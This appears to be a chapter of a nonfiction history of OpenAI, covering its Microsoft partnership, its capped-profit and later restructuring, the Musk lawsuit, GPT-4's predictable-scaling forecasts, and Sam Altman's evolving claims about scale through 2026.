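By January 2018 Microsoft's executives doubted that OpenAI was worth a bigger deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. In March, when Scott learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he asked in an email whether its big donors knew. Musk's lawyers later emphasized that question. Scott testified, according to GeekWire, that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had donated to OpenAI. Later in 2018 Scott learned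 that Hoffman was investing in the new arm himself.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced that arm in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained in *OpenAI LP* that it had noticed the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and OpenAI knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much money while serving its mission.

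OpenAI's answer was a capped-profit company, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit that OpenAI agreed with each of them in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI said it expected the limit to be lower in later rounds.

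The partnership's first duty was to OpenAI's charter, even at investors' expense. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. These rules governed formal decisions but did not address the subtler pressure to keep investors willing to fund a company that needed billions more every few years.

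OpenAI's reason for the change was essentially the observation from its 2018 compute analysis. Kaplan and colleagues would not publish their scaling laws for another ten months. Scott testified that he had heard about the capped-profit structure in 2018, so OpenAI had designed it before announcing GPT-2.

### What changed Microsoft's mind

On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. The public copy of the thread, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), has long redactions, but the main argument is legible. Scott had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories while they competed over game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

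His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Even with Google's published design, Microsoft took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott reported that one measure of question answering in Google Search had jumped 10 percentage points because of such models. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". OpenAI's GPT-2 was already more than four times the size of BERT-large. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

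Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, they argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer with demands large enough to show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such a customer in its own researchers. Scott added that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build a comparable programme itself without delay and risk.

Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead of making such a large bet on OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott had pressed ahead because they thought transformers and large language models were more promising than other approaches. He said this years later, after the bet had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the 2019 email. But the email fits his account in one respect, since language models had caught Scott's attention.

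Microsoft could have made this investment without believing the scaling hypothesis. Someone who thought AGI was a fantasy could still have wanted better search results, a more capable cloud and a way to catch up with Google. The investment is therefore weak evidence that informed outsiders shared OpenAI's view of scale.

### The terms of July 2019

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, with a commercial licence to its technology. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, but said "that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead.

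Microsoft also gained a veto over what the agreement called "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution. These needed the consent of investing partners who had together put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%. It had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft never rejected an approval request. The veto still gave Microsoft a strong position whenever OpenAI wanted to reorganise.

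Hood pointed out that the profit cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure. OpenAI would spend much of what it raised on computing and could now buy it only from Microsoft. By October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, was calling the $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

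### Compute in exchange for commercial rights

The partnership's first large result was a supercomputer, which Microsoft announced in May 2020. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, and fast network links between its servers let one model train across many of them. Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI and ranked it among the world's five most powerful publicly known machines. Scott compared the project to Formula 1, whose technology later reaches ordinary cars. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the supercomputer, according to Microsoft (2020).

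In June OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API, which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering this instead of publishing the models. It needed revenue, few outsiders could afford to run models this large, and an API let it cut off customers who misused the models. The last reason addressed its worry about GPT-2, which it could not take back after publishing it. As with staged release, outsiders cannot tell how much safety mattered compared with revenue.

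Three months later Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI's post described a licence for Microsoft's products and services, without the word "exclusive". OpenAI (2020) stressed that other customers would keep their access through the API. Musk tweeted that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Internal notes show Microsoft's executives discussing the impression that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI.

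OpenAI launched its API fifteen months after stating that it should focus exclusively on research, "not commercial products". The commercial pressure then increased. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that he would like "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed that deal, worth up to $2 billion, in March and kept it private until January 2023.

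In 2022 the goal that people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. Murati's notes are the clearest evidence that Microsoft's wishes shaped OpenAI's work, because she wrote them at the time and they record a specific figure and a consequence.

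Microsoft took on risk too. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that the partnership was a "one-way door", since Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. In April 2022, as he prepared the $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI as the next Microsoft. (IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.)

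OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the $10 billion deal followed in January 2023. A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. From 2025, that return could grow by 20% a year, roughly doubling in four years. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

### How the bargain loosened

OpenAI outgrew both its dependence on one cloud provider and its profit cap. In October 2025 it converted the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the conversion, and a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the conversion. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder but still appoints the company's directors.

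The table combines the terms that OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) published with GeekWire's account of the earlier ones.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Microsoft has first refusal on new computing contracts | OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure and may buy computing elsewhere | OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud, though they appear first on Azure |
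| Licence to models | Exclusive, but ends if OpenAI's board declares AGI | Exclusive until an independent panel confirms AGI; some rights run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's stake | Returns up to a cap | About 27%, worth $135 billion, with no cap | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Continue | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total limit |

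The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), an Ars Technica report. GeekWire reports a limit of $38 billion.

According to Wetter, Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running the models, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of that year (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and its adjusted losses also grew (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Growth then stalled, with revenue running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier (The Wall Street Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*).

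Park (2026), summarising the Journal's report for the South Korean site iNews24, put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. That is 15 years of revenue at the November rate. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash, and investors had recently valued it at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has shown that it can raise money for compute on a scale that seemed absurd in 2019, but it is still unclear whether its customers will eventually pay for that compute.

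### Did the mission require the money?

Musk complained that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had used it to build a business that enriched them. He asked the court to order up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, remove both men, and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Ruwitch (2026).

OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit structure, and that talks had failed because he wanted full control. Questioned by Microsoft's lawyer, Nadella confirmed that Musk had never contacted him to object to the 2019 investment, the GPT-3 licence or the 2023 deal. Nadella argued that Microsoft had taken a risk nobody else would take, and had helped to create one of the world's largest nonprofits. The foundation is among the largest by the value of its shares, but under cross-examination Nadella could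 not name any full-time employee it had before March 2026, or any grants or research it had produced.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, and Musk had filed in 2024. Jurors concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), and they did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).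 Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a more basic objection in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. She argues that OpenAI chose to pursue scale and then presented the resulting harms as unavoidable. Those harms fall partly on people who had no say in the choice, such as poorly paid data workers in Kenya and communities that share water and power with data centres. As an alternative, she points to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built a speech recognition system for its own language using a small amount of data that the community agreed to provide.

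OpenAI's statements partly support her. It wrote in 2019 that it had "decided" to scale faster, and it described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "whether built by us or not". That mission, as worded, does not require a supercomputer. OpenAI linked the two in its 2018 charter, where it claimed that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Te Hiku's speech recogniser does not refute that claim, since a system for one language can be useful without being a step towards AGI. But the claim is a judgement about strategy, and the scaling laws are not evidence for or against it.

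GPT-3 alone did not require billions of dollars. If each of the supercomputer's 10,000 GPUs performed 30 trillion useful operations a second, around a quarter of the theoretical peak for chips of the time, the machine could have finished the training run in about 12 days. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $6 million to $9 million. OpenAI says its nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so it could in principle have paid for the run. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size, on a French public supercomputer.

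But the final training run was only part of the cost. OpenAI also had to pay for staff, failed experiments and running the model once customers arrived. BigScience had the advantage of copying a model design that OpenAI had already shown to work. OpenAI also needed someone to build a kind of machine that generally couldn't be rented. Above all, it was planning for GPT-3's successors. If each model was to use many times the compute of the last, donations would have run out within a generation or two.

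## GPT-4: what could be predicted, and what Sam Altman said about scale

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Training it reportedly cost $100 million (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*), more than ten times the estimate above for GPT-3. At that price, a lab cannot train the model several times with different settings and keep the best one, so OpenAI wanted to predict how GPT-4 would perform before spending the money. It forecast the model's loss accurately and its results on some programming problems fairly well. Altman went much further in public and talked about the arrival of AGI, which nobody has a formula for predicting.

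### Forecasting the loss

Predictable scaling is OpenAI's term for forecasting a large model's results from much smaller models that it trains in the same way. The formula for loss in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's final loss and C its training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, like E in DeepMind's Chinchilla formula. The other term, aC^b, is the loss that more compute can remove. The exponent b is negative, so this term shrinks as C grows. The coefficient a is the term's value when C equals 1.

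OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve with three constants to their losses, and extending the curve to GPT-4's compute. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of that compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it.

OpenAI did not publish the constants, so the ones in this example are invented. If GPT-4's compute is 1, a is 0.2, b is −0.1 and c is 1.0, GPT-4 has a loss of 1.20. A model with a ten-thousandth of the compute has a loss of 0.2 × 10^0.4 + 1.0, or about 1.50, and one with a millionth has a loss of about 1.80. A plain power law, without c, fitted to the two smaller models would give a forecast of 1.05 for GPT-4, which is far too low. To avoid this error, a lab has to measure its small models accurately enough to see how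 quickly the fall in loss is slowing down.

Such accuracy takes many small training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using the best training settings they could find at each size. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, which helps a lab in OpenAI's position that can train a tiny model hundreds of times but GPT-4 only once.

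OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. Private code was a sensible choice because it is unlikely to have leaked onto the web pages used to train GPT-4. But code is only one kind of text, and it is more regular than most prose.

Outsiders cannot check the fit by refitting the curve, or find out whether OpenAI tried other formulas first. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The best support comes from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), in which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues published their experiments. They forecast the loss of two models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, from experiments that used 300 times less compute. OpenAI extrapolated much further, but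 by the same kind of method, and there is little reason to doubt its result.

### Forecasting test scores

Knowing a model's loss does not tell a customer whether it can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula, in which α and k are positive constants and the mean is over a group of problems:

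−mean log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes slow early progress visible. Suppose k is 0.2, an invented value, and a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute solves a particular problem on 1% of attempts. With a tenth of that model's compute, the pass rate would be only 0.07%. Each tenfold increase from 1% would raise it, first to 5.5%, then to 16%, and finally to 31% at GPT-4's compute. On an ordinary graph the ability seems to appear suddenly, but the logarithm of the pass rate follows a regular curve.

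But zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and split the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished, basing them on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. The method can't forecast performance on problems that small models never solve, which is where a new ability would show up.

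OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gave the example of a task called "hindsight neglect". In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast from the smaller models would have failed.

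OpenAI published no forecasts for the exam results that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the 10th. But both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination and 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English Language.

Other researchers have since had some success at forecasting test scores. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model across 17 tests to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. They predicted loss from compute, then error from loss, and warned that single tests are harder to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) relates accuracy directly to compute, with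 a formula much like OpenAI's for HumanEval. On 12 common tests, its forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on school mathematics.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The researchers found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models' test scores. But they estimated these abilities in GPT-4 from its scores on simpler tests, so OpenAI could not have used this method alone to forecast GPT-4's performance before training it.

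Some of the evidence against such forecasts comes from the same data. Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 tests selected from 46, keeping only those on which at least one small model had scored 10 points above chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell with scale, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Small details also mattered. Scores on a test of common sense followed an irregular path in one study and a regular one in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

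Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the correct one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a science test, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of individual questions. But a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other choices. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 6%, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 7%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer. When the researchers measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other choices, it tracked compute closely for only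 40% of questions. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the link further.

So average scores across tests are easier to forecast than scores on single tests, and forecasts work best once smaller models already have some of the ability. OpenAI dropped the problems its small models never solved, Gadre and colleagues dropped tests with scores near chance, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to results at least 5 points above chance. These choices are reasonable for forecasting, but they exclude the abilities that would surprise people most.

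Research in 2026 has reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tests was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fixed formula, but it still needs earlier scores to start from. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

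### Altman on parameters, compute and money

When Altman talks about scale, he sometimes means the number of parameters, sometimes compute, and sometimes the money to pay for it. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, he said at an MIT event that AI was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He was talking about parameters, though Meyer's headline took the remark to mean that giant models were over. He compared the race for more parameters to the chip industry's old race for clock speed, according to the AI news site The Decoder, and said that capability was what mattered. His view is consistent with Chinchilla outperforming a larger model, and it does not imply that OpenAI would want less compute.

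Altman also said at Davos in January 2024 that a breakthrough in energy was needed to power the computing he expected to need. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said, and his next sentence was "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion." TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reprinted the first sentence in August 2026 under a headline about the path to superintelligent AI, although Altman was not talking about AI methods.

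Speaking about funding in spring 2024, Altman told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it stayed on course to create far more value for society than it spent and found a way to pay the bills, according to the transcript published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024). Fortune (2024) quoted only the second condition. OpenAI later raised $110 billion in a single round, more than twice the largest yearly figure he had named. Two weeks after that round, he called the cost of infrastructure one of the hardest parts of the business (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

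In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though it could take longer, The Decoder reported. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. Such a date cannot be calculated from the scaling laws, because nobody knows what loss a superintelligent model would have, or whether a low enough loss would make a model superintelligent.

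That November he posted "there is no wall" on X, without saying what kind of scaling he meant. He said more in an interview with the head of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* includes a rough transcription, in which Altman describes a "religious level belief" at OpenAI's founding that progress from scale would not stop, and says the scaling results came later. This fits OpenAI's large request to Microsoft in 2017, well before it had any scaling laws.

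Altman made his most precise claim about scale in February 2025, in the essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he named were training compute, data and inference compute (the computing a model does when it answers). He added that it appeared possible to spend arbitrary amounts of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".

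The evidence did not support so strong a claim. The laws that hold over many orders of magnitude relate compute to loss, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence to use in place of loss. A logarithm also gives the same gain for every tenfold increase in resources, whereas the gains shrink under the formula for GPT-4. In the invented example above, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.10 and the fourth by only 0.05. Altman could still be right if each small drop in loss is worth more than the one before, as Branwen had argued in 2020, but scaling laws do not measure that.

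By Altman's own formula, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. His case for spending therefore depends on another of his observations, for which he gave no figures, that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential".

His forecasts then became bolder. In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". In September he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He also speculated that with 10 gigawatts AI might find a cure for cancer, though no scaling law relates computing capacity to medical cures.

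By October 2026 Altman was also talking about how people use the models. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, discussed serious flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Collison asked why finding them had taken so long. Altman answered that the models kept getting better "fairly rapidly", and that people "just hadn't really used them to go look". People can do more of that looking without a larger model, by using more computing to run existing ones. The interview also covered how such computing makes it possible to run huge swarms of agents.

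These statements mostly agree, since a company can lose interest in parameter counts and still want more compute of every kind, electricity and money. But Altman's claim became easier to satisfy as he widened it. Once "resources" include the computing used to answer questions, the claim could stay true even if larger pretraining runs stopped helping. His promise of predictable gains is also in tension with OpenAI's warning in the GPT-4 report that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

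### Reasoning training and the call to slow down

Most of GPT-4's ability came from pretraining. OpenAI compared the model before and after its later training on human feedback and found that both versions did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, rely on more than pretraining. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and labs train them with reinforcement learning that rewards attempts that reach a correct result. This takes extra compute, both in training and each time the model answers a question.

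Altman called this a "breakthrough" in a September 2025 post about OpenAI researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. They had led GPT-4's pretraining and helped develop the first ideas behind reasoning models. Earlier, they had scaled up reinforcement learning for OpenAI's Dota project when the conventional wisdom was that it wouldn't scale.

OpenAI's general expectation that more compute would keep improving its models has therefore held up well. The strong scaling hypothesis has held up less well, because the later gains also needed a new way of training, as Brown and colleagues had expected. Collison made a similar point about hacking. He said models had become very good at it, "but not just totally emergently", since labs had trained them for it with reinforcement learning. Altman did not dispute this.

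Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, and Altman's forecast that they would produce novel insights in 2026 came true. Speaking at Stanford that year, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture people had long failed to resolve. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He conceded that the models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgement. Outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs, partly because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute figures, which they would need as a baseline.

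On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki, by then its chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards. In July he had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that Altman reposted the essay and called it important. The day the essay was published, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. By mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running models, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

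Pachocki, who did not doubt that scaling works, was worried about "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence", for which he thought nobody was prepared. That worry is more serious because forecasts are still weakest for abilities that smaller models lack. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that predicting capabilities accurately was important for safety, but a lab may discover a dangerous ability only after training the model that has it. The faster the lab scales, the less time it has to respond before the next model.
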